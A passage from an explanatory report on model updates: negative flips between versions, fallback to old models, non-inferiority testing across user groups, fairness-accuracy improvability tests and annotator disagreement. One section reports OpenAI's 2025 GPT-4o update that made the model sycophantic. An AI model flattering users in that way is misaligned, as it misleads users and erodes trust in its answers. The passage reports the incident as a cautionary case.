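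In the disease example, BADR could weight the two groups equally and predict 40%. That prediction is Pareto-optimal, but replacing the ordinary model with it harms the younger patients. For the losses and models that BADR is designed for, it cannot lower one group's training loss below that of a fully trained ordinary model without raising another group's. Tanji and colleagues report that BADR improves fairness without lowering overall accuracy on test data, but one of the groups could still be worse off.

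The result covers only training loss at the minimum. Performance on new data can still improve for every group, as it did with RandAugment. A later section explains statistical tests of whether a particular rule can still be improved for every group.

New information can also help. If the older patients' higher risk comes from high blood pressure, a model that knows each patient's blood pressure may predict risk more accurately for both groups without knowing anyone's age. Bias bounties could help show where such information is missing. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that when many people have tried and failed to improve a model for a group with a high error rate, the developer probably needs better data about that group.

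## Questions and users that lose when a model is replaced

An update can cause many negative flips, breaking answers that the old model got right, even when the average score rises. Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 questions to an old model and its replacement, with these results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 640 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 210 |

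On 1,000 questions, the new model corrects 90 of the old model's wrong answers but gets 60 questions wrong that the old model got right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. Some researchers divide these 60 negative flips by all 1,000 questions, which gives a negative flip rate of 6%. Others divide by the 700 questions that the old model got right, which gives 8.6%.

The choice of denominator matters most when the old model was weak. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared a small model called Phi 1 with its successor, Phi 1.5, after fine-tuning both on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 3.4% to 30.0%. Only 2.0% of all answers flipped from right to wrong, but these were 59% of the answers Phi 1 had got right.

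Accuracy figures alone leave the number of flips wide open. With 70% before and 73% after, it could be anything from zero to 270, the number of questions the new model gets wrong. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would be 700 × 0.27 = 189. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use this as a yardstick:

relative rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − *e*ₒₗ𝒹) × *e*ₙₑw],

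where the rate covers all questions and the two *e*s are the old and new error rates. In the example, the relative rate is 60/189, or about 32%.

### Flips without any improvement

Yan and colleagues studied two copies of an image classifier, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses balance, replacing one copy with the other changes 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong and leaves accuracy unchanged.

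In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in language models that classify text. In their main comparison, across four tasks and five replacements for BERT, at least 1.98% of all answers flipped from right to wrong, while the average reported accuracy gain was only 1.4 points. Even when they just retrained BERT with a new random seed, 2.3% to 4.2% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. These classifiers always give the same answer to the same question, so a user can't recover a lost answer by asking again.

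Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one. Yan and colleagues did this, giving extra weight to images the old model had classified correctly. The negative flip rate fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, and the error rate hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the negative flip rate further, to 1.7%, but required about 16 times as many parameters, which they consider impractical for large-scale use.

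Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers changed from right to wrong. They then trained the new model further, towards the old model's predictions wherever it predicted the wrong next token and towards the ordinary new model's predictions elsewhere.

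This cut the negative flip rate by about 40%, to 6.1%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The relative rate fell proportionally less, from 52% to 41%, so more than half of the reduction in the negative flip rate came with the higher accuracy rather than from closer agreement with Llama 1.

### Thirty comparisons with flips in every one

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. It reports flip counts for five of them and treats the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model is so much stronger. The table shows the total counts for those five.

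| Benchmark | Old model right | Flipped to wrong | Share | Range across updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 4,901 | 1,367 | 28% | 25–29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 672 | 260 | 39% | 29–47% |
| GSM8K (easier mathematics) | 4,534 | 325 | 7% | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 8,185 | 923 | 11% | 5–55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 436 | 71 | 16% | 10–25% |
| MBPP (programming) | 1,108 | 136 | 12% | 10–14% |

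Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, but some answers changed from right to wrong in all 30. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, for example, the score on MMLU-Pro rose by 2.1 points. Qwen3 corrected about 428 of Qwen2.5's wrong answers but missed 365 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss. The models had to answer those questions without reasoning first, and on GPQA they did little better than guessing among four options. If the old model guessed correctly and the new model doesn't, that counts as a flip, even though the new model is no less capable of answering the question.

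### Sending risky questions back to the old model

If a developer could tell which answers had flipped, they could use the old model for those questions and the new model for the rest. In the example with 1,000 questions, a perfect version of this *fallback* would get 790 right, more than either model alone, without breaking any of the old model's correct answers.

Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify the flips. The simplest is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability per token. Other signals compare the two models. *Likelihood drift*, for instance, takes the new model's answer *y*, which has *T* tokens, and computes

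[log *p*ₙₑw(*y*) − log *p*ₒₗ𝒹(*y*)] / *T*.

A high value means that the old model would have been much less likely to write that answer.

They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random flipped answer as riskier than a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85. On harder mathematics and on programming, adding likelihood drift or a similar comparison often helped, but not for every update. On HumanEval, adding one raised the score by about 0.2 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.1 for the Mistral one. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

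In real use, the developer doesn't know which questions the old model would have got right. Without that information, the confidence score on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence mostly identifies hard questions, and the old model also got many of those wrong, so replacing it lost no correct answers on them.

Sheng and Lu then tried the fallback in three cases by sending the riskiest tenth of questions to the old model. Sending a random tenth would catch about 10% of the flips.

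| Update and benchmark | Flips caught by comparing models | Flips caught by confidence | Accuracy change when comparing models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 27% | 40% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 31% | 15% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29% | 0% | +1.8 |

Accuracy improved clearly in only one case, because the fallback also undoes some of the new model's gains. In the example with 1,000 questions, sending a random tenth back to the old model would restore about six broken answers and lose about nine fixed ones. The Gemma result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 17 flips and Sheng and Lu chose the signal after seeing the results. Computing that signal also requires the old model's answer to every question, so the developer would have to run both models all the time.

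### How much of the flipping is luck

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If the chance of a right answer is *p* both before and after an update, and each version is run once, the old version will be right and the new one wrong (a negative flip) with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% when *p* is 0.5 and 9% when it is 0.9.

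A single run of each version can also miss a real loss. If the chance of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the two runs show a negative flip only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6) the new model appears to have fixed the answer.

The remedy is to ask each question many times, as in the comparison on AIME problems described earlier. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each before and after two updates. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, a single run with the randomness switched off showed 329 changed answers in either direction. Repeated sampling did not confirm 83 of them (25%). It found 425 changed questions in total, and the single run had missed 179 of those (42%).

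Ten runs are still too few for many questions. Under Cacioli's threshold, a difference of two right answers in ten counts as a real change for the Llama pair. But if both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores over ten runs will differ by at least two about half the time.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used 50 runs per question on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a change as reliable only if it was statistically significant and the chance of a right answer moved by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the version labels at random, they found essentially no reliable changes, so luck explains very few of those in the real data.

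They also picked one run per question to see what an ordinary comparison would have shown. Across three updates it produced 175 negative flips:

- 87 were reliable losses.
- 54 were unclear even after 50 runs.
- 26 were questions on which the versions performed about equally well.
- 8 were questions on which the new model was reliably better.

Repeated sampling confirmed about half of the apparent losses. There were 202 reliable losses in total, but only 87 of them appeared as negative flips in the single runs, so randomness hid real losses as well as creating false ones.

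### The previous version's lead in a 2026 release

In Xu and Wu's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on two of three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 53.0% to Sol's 48.9% on olympiad mathematics and 64.6% to 60.7% on following instructions, while Sol led by 67.1% to 65.7% on graduate-level knowledge. The table also shows the number of reliable changes among the 900 questions.

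| Update | Benchmarks where the old model leads | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0 of 3 | 92 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 67 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 3 | 96 | 69 |

Each update caused reliable losses on all three benchmarks, including those where the average rose. Some losses were temporary. The two successive updates caused 133 losses in total, but a customer who switched directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol would have seen only 69.

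Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models often succeed on some runs and fail on others, so routine work would probably show fewer changes. A very high score for the new model also limits how many answers can have changed from right to wrong. The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems where Sol had scored 83.0%, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026). At most 2.4% of those answers can have changed from right to wrong.

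Whether a flip harms a user can depend on how they use the answer. Sol's loss of 3.9 points on following instructions shrinks to 0.04 points when the scoring ignores small differences in format. Someone reading the answer might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

### From questions to users

Most people ask many questions, so their gains and losses partly cancel. Suppose a user asks 100 questions typical of the 1,000 in the first example. On average, the user gains three right answers, but has about an 18% chance of getting fewer right answers than before. With 1,000 such questions, that chance is below 1%.

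But real users specialise, and asking more questions doesn't help someone if the new model is worse at their subject. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 improved at economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen3 got worse only at law. A user whose questions the old model always answered correctly can't gain accuracy from an update but can lose it.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what people value in a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

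Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because the trial users liked it. It finished the release on 25 April. Three days later it began returning everyone to the previous version, which it still had, and this took about 24 hours.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it considered better, and many users objected. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that people were mourning models that had served them as therapists and friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

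Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back GPT-4o. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued it, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

Upvotes don't measure what share of users were worse off, and complaints can come from a vocal minority. But an update that makes even one user worse off is not a Pareto improvement. Whether an update leaves users worse off also depends on who judges. In April the trial users liked a model that OpenAI later decided was bad for them, and in August OpenAI preferred a model that some users thought was worse. OpenAI had conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

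### What it costs to keep the old model

If each question counts as a party, almost no update that replaces the old model is a Pareto improvement. Popular chatbots answer so many questions that even a small risk to each one makes some loss almost certain, as in the earlier calculation for a hundred parties.

If the old model stays available at the same price, speed and usage limits, a user who prefers it can keep using it and lose nothing from the update. In August 2025, though, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. Even with both models available, a user who wants the better answer to every question has to know which model to ask, and Sheng and Lu's signals mostly failed to identify the right one.

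Keeping the old model available also takes hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, and keeping a second one of the same size ready doubles that. Echterhoff and colleagues say that holding both versions in memory is often infeasible for large models. If both models answer every question, the amount of computation roughly doubles too. Letting each user choose one model avoids the extra computation, but the developer still has to reserve machines for a model that fewer and fewer people may use.

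These costs grow with every release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so keeping every version would have meant running six models, including the sycophantic one that OpenAI withdrew because it considered its behaviour a safety concern. Companies that sell access to their models usually retire old versions on a published schedule, as Xu and Wu point out, and customers have to move to a newer one or lose access. People who use open models can keep the old version but have to pay for the hardware to run it.

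## How to tell whether an update harms nobody

The more groups or objectives a developer checks, the less often an update passes for all of them. The update may actually harm one of those added, or measurement noise can make one that improved appear to have gotten worse. Collecting more data helps only with the second problem.

### Real losers

If each of *k* parties gains from an update with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them gain with probability *p*ᵏ.

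| Chance that each party gains | 5 parties | 20 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For an even chance that everyone gains, each of 20 parties needs a 96.6% chance of gaining, and each of 100 parties needs 99.3%.

An update is more likely to benefit every party when their gains are correlated. Suppose each of 20 parties gains from 90% of updates. If their gains are independent, all 20 gain from about 12% of updates. If their gains are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between any two parties, the figure rises to about 48%. With perfect correlation, it is 90%.

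An update is less likely to benefit every party when their interests conflict. Ten parties can each gain from 90% of updates even though every update harms one of them, if each is harmed equally often. Each party's separate success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often they all gain. To find out, a developer has to record every party's result for each update.

### Apparent losers

Suppose an update truly raises accuracy by one percentage point in each of 20 groups of users. In each group, the update fixes 10.5% of questions and breaks 9.5%, so on 20% of questions either the old or the new model is right, but not both.

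Score each question +1 if the update fixes it, −1 if the update breaks it and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01, which is the gain of one point, and the variance is 0.105 + 0.095 − 0.01², or about 0.20. With *n* test questions per group, the standard error of the measured change is therefore

√(0.20/*n*),

which is 1.41 points for 1,000 questions and 0.45 points for 10,000.

With 1,000 questions, the true gain is 0.71 standard errors above zero. Under a normal approximation, each group then has a 76% chance of showing no loss. If each group has its own test questions, the chance that all 20 show no loss is 0.76²⁰, or about 0.4%. Counting exact ties, which the normal curve ignores, as "no loss" raises this to about 0.6%. On average, nearly five groups appear to get worse even though all 20 improved.

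With 10,000 questions per group, the true gain is 2.24 standard errors above zero, so each group has a 98.7% chance of showing no loss. The chance that none of the 20 groups shows a loss is about 77%.

These figures assume that both models answer the same questions. If the developer tested each model on a different set, and the models were right about 70% of the time, the variance would roughly double and the 77% would fall to 29%.

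A cautious developer might require a statistically significant gain in each group at the 5% level, which means each measured gain must exceed 1.645 standard errors. With 10,000 questions per group, an update that helps every group would pass in any one group 72% of the time, but in all 20 only 0.15% of the time. To accept such an update 80% of the time, the developer would need about 31,000 questions per group, or 620,000 in all.

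### Allowing a small loss

Drug regulators have a similar problem when a new treatment only has to be about as good as an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the usual solution. Researchers choose a *non-inferiority margin* Δ, the largest loss they would accept. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments and conclude that the new one is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −Δ.

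Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) apply the same idea to models in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They replace the old model only if the new one passes a non-inferiority test in every group.

Suppose the developer in the example tolerates a loss of up to one point. A group passes if its measured change minus 1.645 standard errors is at least −1 point. With 10,000 questions, the true gain is two points, or 4.47 standard errors, above that limit. Each group then has a 99.8% chance of passing, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 4.47 − 1.645 = 2.83. All 20 groups pass about 95% of the time.

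| Requirement for every group | One group, 1,000 questions | All 20, 1,000 questions | One group, 10,000 questions | All 20, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measured loss | 76% | 0.4% | 98.7% | 77% |
| Significant gain | 17% | almost never | 72% | 0.15% |
| Loss of more than one point ruled out | 41% | almost never | 99.8% | 95% |

The margin helps so much here because every group truly gains. If the update left every group unchanged, the true change would be only one point above the limit, and all 20 groups would pass together just 0.15% of the time. An update that improves one skill and leaves everything else unchanged is therefore hard to certify, even though it harms no group.

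A test with a margin also passes some groups that get worse. With 10,000 questions, a group that truly loses half a point still passes 30% of the time. The table allows a 5% chance of passing a group that loses a full point. At the stricter 2.5% level in the European Medicines Agency's draft, the chance that all 20 groups pass falls from 95% to 89%.

The calculation treats every question as independent, which is often wrong. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops non-inferiority tests for data that come in clusters. Suppose the questions come in sets of ten about the same document, and scores within a set have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. All 20 groups would pass the one-point test only 32% of the time.

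A poorly designed test can make an update look safer than it is. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that can't detect real differences makes two treatments look more alike, which raises the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority. The same should hold for models. If half the test questions are so easy that both models always get them right, a two-point drop on the other half lowers the overall score by only one point.

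Many developers release an update unless some group has become significantly worse. This "no detected harm" rule sounds similar to a non-inferiority test but gives much weaker protection, and noisy data make it easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that made one of 32 groups 2.2 points worse, when the tolerated loss was 2 points. With 512 test items per group, the update passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%.

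### Why twenty tests need no correction

Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter. If a drug company could claim success whenever any of 20 independent tests came out significant at the 5% level, a useless drug would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

A rule that requires every test to pass doesn't need this correction. Suppose an update harms one group by more than the margin. The developer can accept it only if that group passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 19 tests to pass too can't raise the chance of acceptance above 5%. This holds for any number of groups and any correlation between them.

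Every additional test is another chance to reject a good update. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves this for the experiments Spotify runs on product changes. If ten independent measures each have an 80% chance of passing when a change is harmless, all ten pass less than 11% of the time. The paper's remedy is to divide the acceptable chance of a mistaken rejection among the tests. To accept a good update 80% of the time with 20 groups, a developer needs enough data to give each group a 99% chance of passing.

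Correcting the significance level anyway does real damage. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an update helped every group by one point, the tolerance was two points, and each group again had 512 test items. The share of trials in which the update passed fell quickly as they added groups:

| Groups | Without correction | With Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 8 | 69% | 16% |
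| 32 | 24% | 0% |

Correlated measurement errors help here, as correlated gains did earlier. The pass rate without correction rose from 24% to 63% when the 32 groups shared half of their random noise, and to 96% when they shared all of it.

The test needs a correction when a developer tries many candidate updates on the same test data and releases any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. The developer can also choose the best candidate on separate data and test only that one. Earlier experiments suggested that someone who keeps proposing changes will eventually find an acceptable one, but each round makes the test data less reliable as evidence.

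### Small groups and groups nobody listed

The precision of each test depends on the number of questions from that group, not on the total. If a group writes 2% of all questions, a random sample of 10,000 questions contains about 200 from that group, and the standard error in the example rises to 3.2 points. The group would pass the one-point non-inferiority test only 16% of the time, even though it truly gains. Under the "no detected harm" rule, a true loss of three points would go undetected 76% of the time.

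A random sample would need half a million questions to include 10,000 from this group. Seeking out the group's members would take fewer questions. A developer who does neither has a strong incentive to merge the group into a larger one or leave it off the list, because a small group can block nearly every update.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each digit was a group, with about 36 test images and a tolerance of three percentage points. Over five runs, the proposed updates averaged 95.4% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old model, but the test rejected all five. The test used a worst-case bound that required accuracy on each digit to rise by about 38 points, which was impossible for any digit the old model already got right more than 90% of the time. Just reducing the bound's allowance for sampling error to three points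 would take about 6,700 images per digit, though less pessimistic tests need fewer.

Data about other groups can sometimes help a developer estimate a model's error on a small group. Models can easily overfit a small group, so their error on its training data can differ from their true error. Requiring a model to work for larger groups too leaves fewer models to choose from, and so less opportunity to fit the small group's quirks. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) uses this to derive tighter bounds on the difference than earlier work, especially for small groups. These bounds do not replace fresh test data where a developer can get it.

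The check doesn't cover groups that nobody has listed. If an unlisted group makes up 5% of a listed one, it can lose 20 points while the listed group loses only one. Listing every combination of characteristics isn't practical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, and a test set of 10,000 questions would have only about ten questions for each combination. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) audited clinical models, and its estimates were already less certain for small groups of heart patients defined by several characteristics.

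*meval* (2025), which presents software for analysing performance by subgroup, warns against looking through the results first and then testing the groups that seem to have done badly, because some groups will look bad by chance. It also warns that comparing every pair of subgroups requires such a large correction for multiple comparisons that real differences can be missed. The correction is necessary for these pairwise comparisons because the analyst is looking for at least one difference, whereas a release rule requires every group to pass.

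*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) replaces the fixed list of groups with a minimum group size. The audit tests the hypothesis that the model performs well enough on every subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the data, so it can expose harm to a group that nobody thought of. But finding no evidence against this hypothesis doesn't certify the model, for the same reason that "no detected harm" doesn't, and the audit doesn't protect groups below the minimum size.

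### Testing whether a better model exists

All these tests require a proposed update. A regulator or court may instead want to know whether the current model can be improved at all. An organisation whose algorithm serves one group worse might argue that it can't reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), by Eric Auerbach, Annie Liang and colleagues, offers a way to test that argument.

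Let *A*₁(*M*) and *A*₂(*M*) be a model's accuracy for two groups, and let *F*(*M*) be the gap between the groups on a chosen measure of fairness. The current model *M* is *improvable* if the permitted class contains a model *M*′ with

*A*₁(*M*′) > (1 + δ_A) *A*₁(*M*),
*A*₂(*M*′) > (1 + δ_A) *A*₂(*M*),
*F*(*M*′) < (1 − δ_F) *F*(*M*).

The two δs set the minimum size of the improvements. If both are zero, any improvement counts. Accuracy must rise for both groups, so levelling down doesn't qualify. All three parties (each group's accuracy and the fairness gap) must improve, which is slightly more than a Pareto improvement requires.

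The starting hypothesis is that no such model exists. The test tries to reject it in four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to search the permitted class for a promising alternative to the current model.
3. Compare the two models on the other part. For each of the three conditions, estimate the uncertainty by the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The alternative counts as an improvement only if all three tests succeed.
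4. Repeat the process with seven random splits, take the median of the seven p-values, and reject the starting hypothesis if the median is below 0.025.

Splitting the data keeps the search from biasing the test, because an alternative that only fits the quirks of the first part will have no advantage on the second. As with the 20 tests above, the three tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, since all three conditions must hold.

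Using the median p-value across the seven splits prevents an analyst from reporting only a lucky split. The threshold for the median is 0.025 rather than 0.05 because the splits reuse the same data, so their results are correlated. If no improvement exists, each split gives a p-value below 0.025 at most 2.5% of the time, so the average number of such splits is at most 7 × 0.025 = 0.175. A median below 0.025 requires at least four such splits, which can happen at most 0.175/4, or about 4.4%, of the time without raising the average above 0.175. The chance of a false rejection therefore stays below 5%, however strongly the splits are correlated.

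This relies on the bootstrap giving accurate p-values, which it does in large samples but not always in smaller ones. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits of how updates change the gaps between groups. Intervals that should have contained the true change 95% of the time did so 92% of the time with one common version of the bootstrap and 85% with another. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's performance, not just the gap.

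### The hospital algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had made famous in 2019. A hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives extra care to people with complex health needs, automatically selecting those with the highest 3% of risk scores. But the scores predicted each patient's medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

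The test evaluated the algorithm on patients' health instead of their costs and rejected the hypothesis that no improvement was possible. The evidence supports a reduction of up to 64% in the disparity between Black and white patients with no loss of accuracy for either group, or accuracy gains of up to 9% without a wider disparity. These are the largest improvements for which the test still rejects the hypothesis that they are impossible, so the best available algorithm could do better.

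For the two groups, the hospital did not face a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, at least when accuracy means finding the sickest patients. But if the programme has a fixed number of places, each newly selected patient displaces another, so replacing the algorithm is not a Pareto improvement when each patient counts as a separate party.

Auerbach and colleagues also tried a version in which accuracy meant predicting costs, the task for which the algorithm was built. The test could not reject the hypothesis that no improvement was possible. This is unsurprising, since a model trained to predict costs leaves less room for improvement on that measure. But failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't show that the disparity is necessary for predicting costs.

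A test can miss an improvement for several reasons. There may be too little data, as in the example with 20 groups, where requiring a significant gain for every group almost always rejected an update that helped them all. The search may have proposed only models that are no better than the current one. The test examines only those models, so more test data won't reveal a better one elsewhere in the permitted class. An improvement may also require information or a type of model that the class excludes.

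Molinari (2025), in *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier*, estimates the whole curve of the best attainable combinations of fairness and accuracy, rather than relying on one proposed alternative. The distance between the current algorithm and the curve indicates how much the algorithm could improve. But the estimate comes from finite data, so an algorithm that seems to lie on the curve may lie some way below it. An organisation that wants to prove its disparity unavoidable would have to show that the data rule out any improvement large enough to matter, which is a much stronger claim than saying a search found no improvement.

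## How often people agree on which answer is better

Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so people who type the same words may want different responses. Making the model larger can't resolve this conflict. How often an update can please everyone therefore depends partly on how often people agree on which response is better.

### Learning one score from many people

To train a reward model, developers usually show annotators two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. The model gives each response a score *r*. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

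*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting score for A is about 0.85 higher than the score for B.

The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the old model gave A and B equally often. With β = 1, the new model gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who prefer A. With β = 5, it gives A almost 99% of the time, even though 30% of annotators prefer B.

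### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which annotators compared pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so annotators were not unanimous on all the remaining pairs. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

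More recent data also show limited agreement. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose one of four labels for every item. All three agreed on 39% of items, two of the three agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random choices would give 6%, 56% and 38%.

Adding people to a panel can only reduce how often it is unanimous. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses data in which five people ranked four statements on a political question. The paper's published error rates imply that all five agreed on about a quarter of the pairs analysed, compared with 6% if they had ranked at random.

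The average share of annotators on the majority side can make agreement look higher than it is. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of summaries of Reddit posts. If annotators chose at random, the average would be 69% for MultiPref, with four annotators per comparison, 75% for HelpSteer2, with three, and about 65% for the summaries, with seven or eight. The MultiPref figure is below chance, probably because of how the researchers handled ties. Only the figure for summaries is clearly above chance. A summary has to match its source, which gives annotators a common standard.

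Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that a model's ordinary responses to a prompt are so alike that comparing them reveals little about how people's preferences differ. The researchers therefore generated deliberately varied sets of responses. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data are better suited to studying unanimity than data from panels of three or four.

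### What they disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs and looked for the causes. One dispute can have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
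| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

An update can still help everyone despite most of these disputes. Given information about who wants short answers, a model can shorten its answers for those users, and it can respond to an ambiguous request with a clarifying question. Disputes about safety are harder to settle this way, because a dangerous answer can harm people other than the user who wanted it.

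Knowing more about a user doesn't guarantee a better response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal details and one without. When the model was told to use the details where appropriate, people preferred the personalized response 39% of the time and the other 42%, with the rest ties. When it was told to use them whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

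Standard reward models also distinguish poorly between disputed and agreed preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale, using combined ratings. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions. A language model trained on such scores is pushed nearly as strongly towards one side of a dispute as towards a response everyone prefers.

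### The same person three days later

People don't always agree with themselves. In the memory study, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 51 times (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called that response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

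Errors in reporting can make unanimity unlikely even when everyone has the same preference. Suppose, as a simple model, that each person has a fixed preference but reports it correctly only with probability *q* each time. Two reports of the same preference match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 68% when *q* is 0.8. With the same *q*, four people who all prefer the same response would give the same answer only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), and ten people who all prefer an updated model's response would all choose it only 11% of the time.

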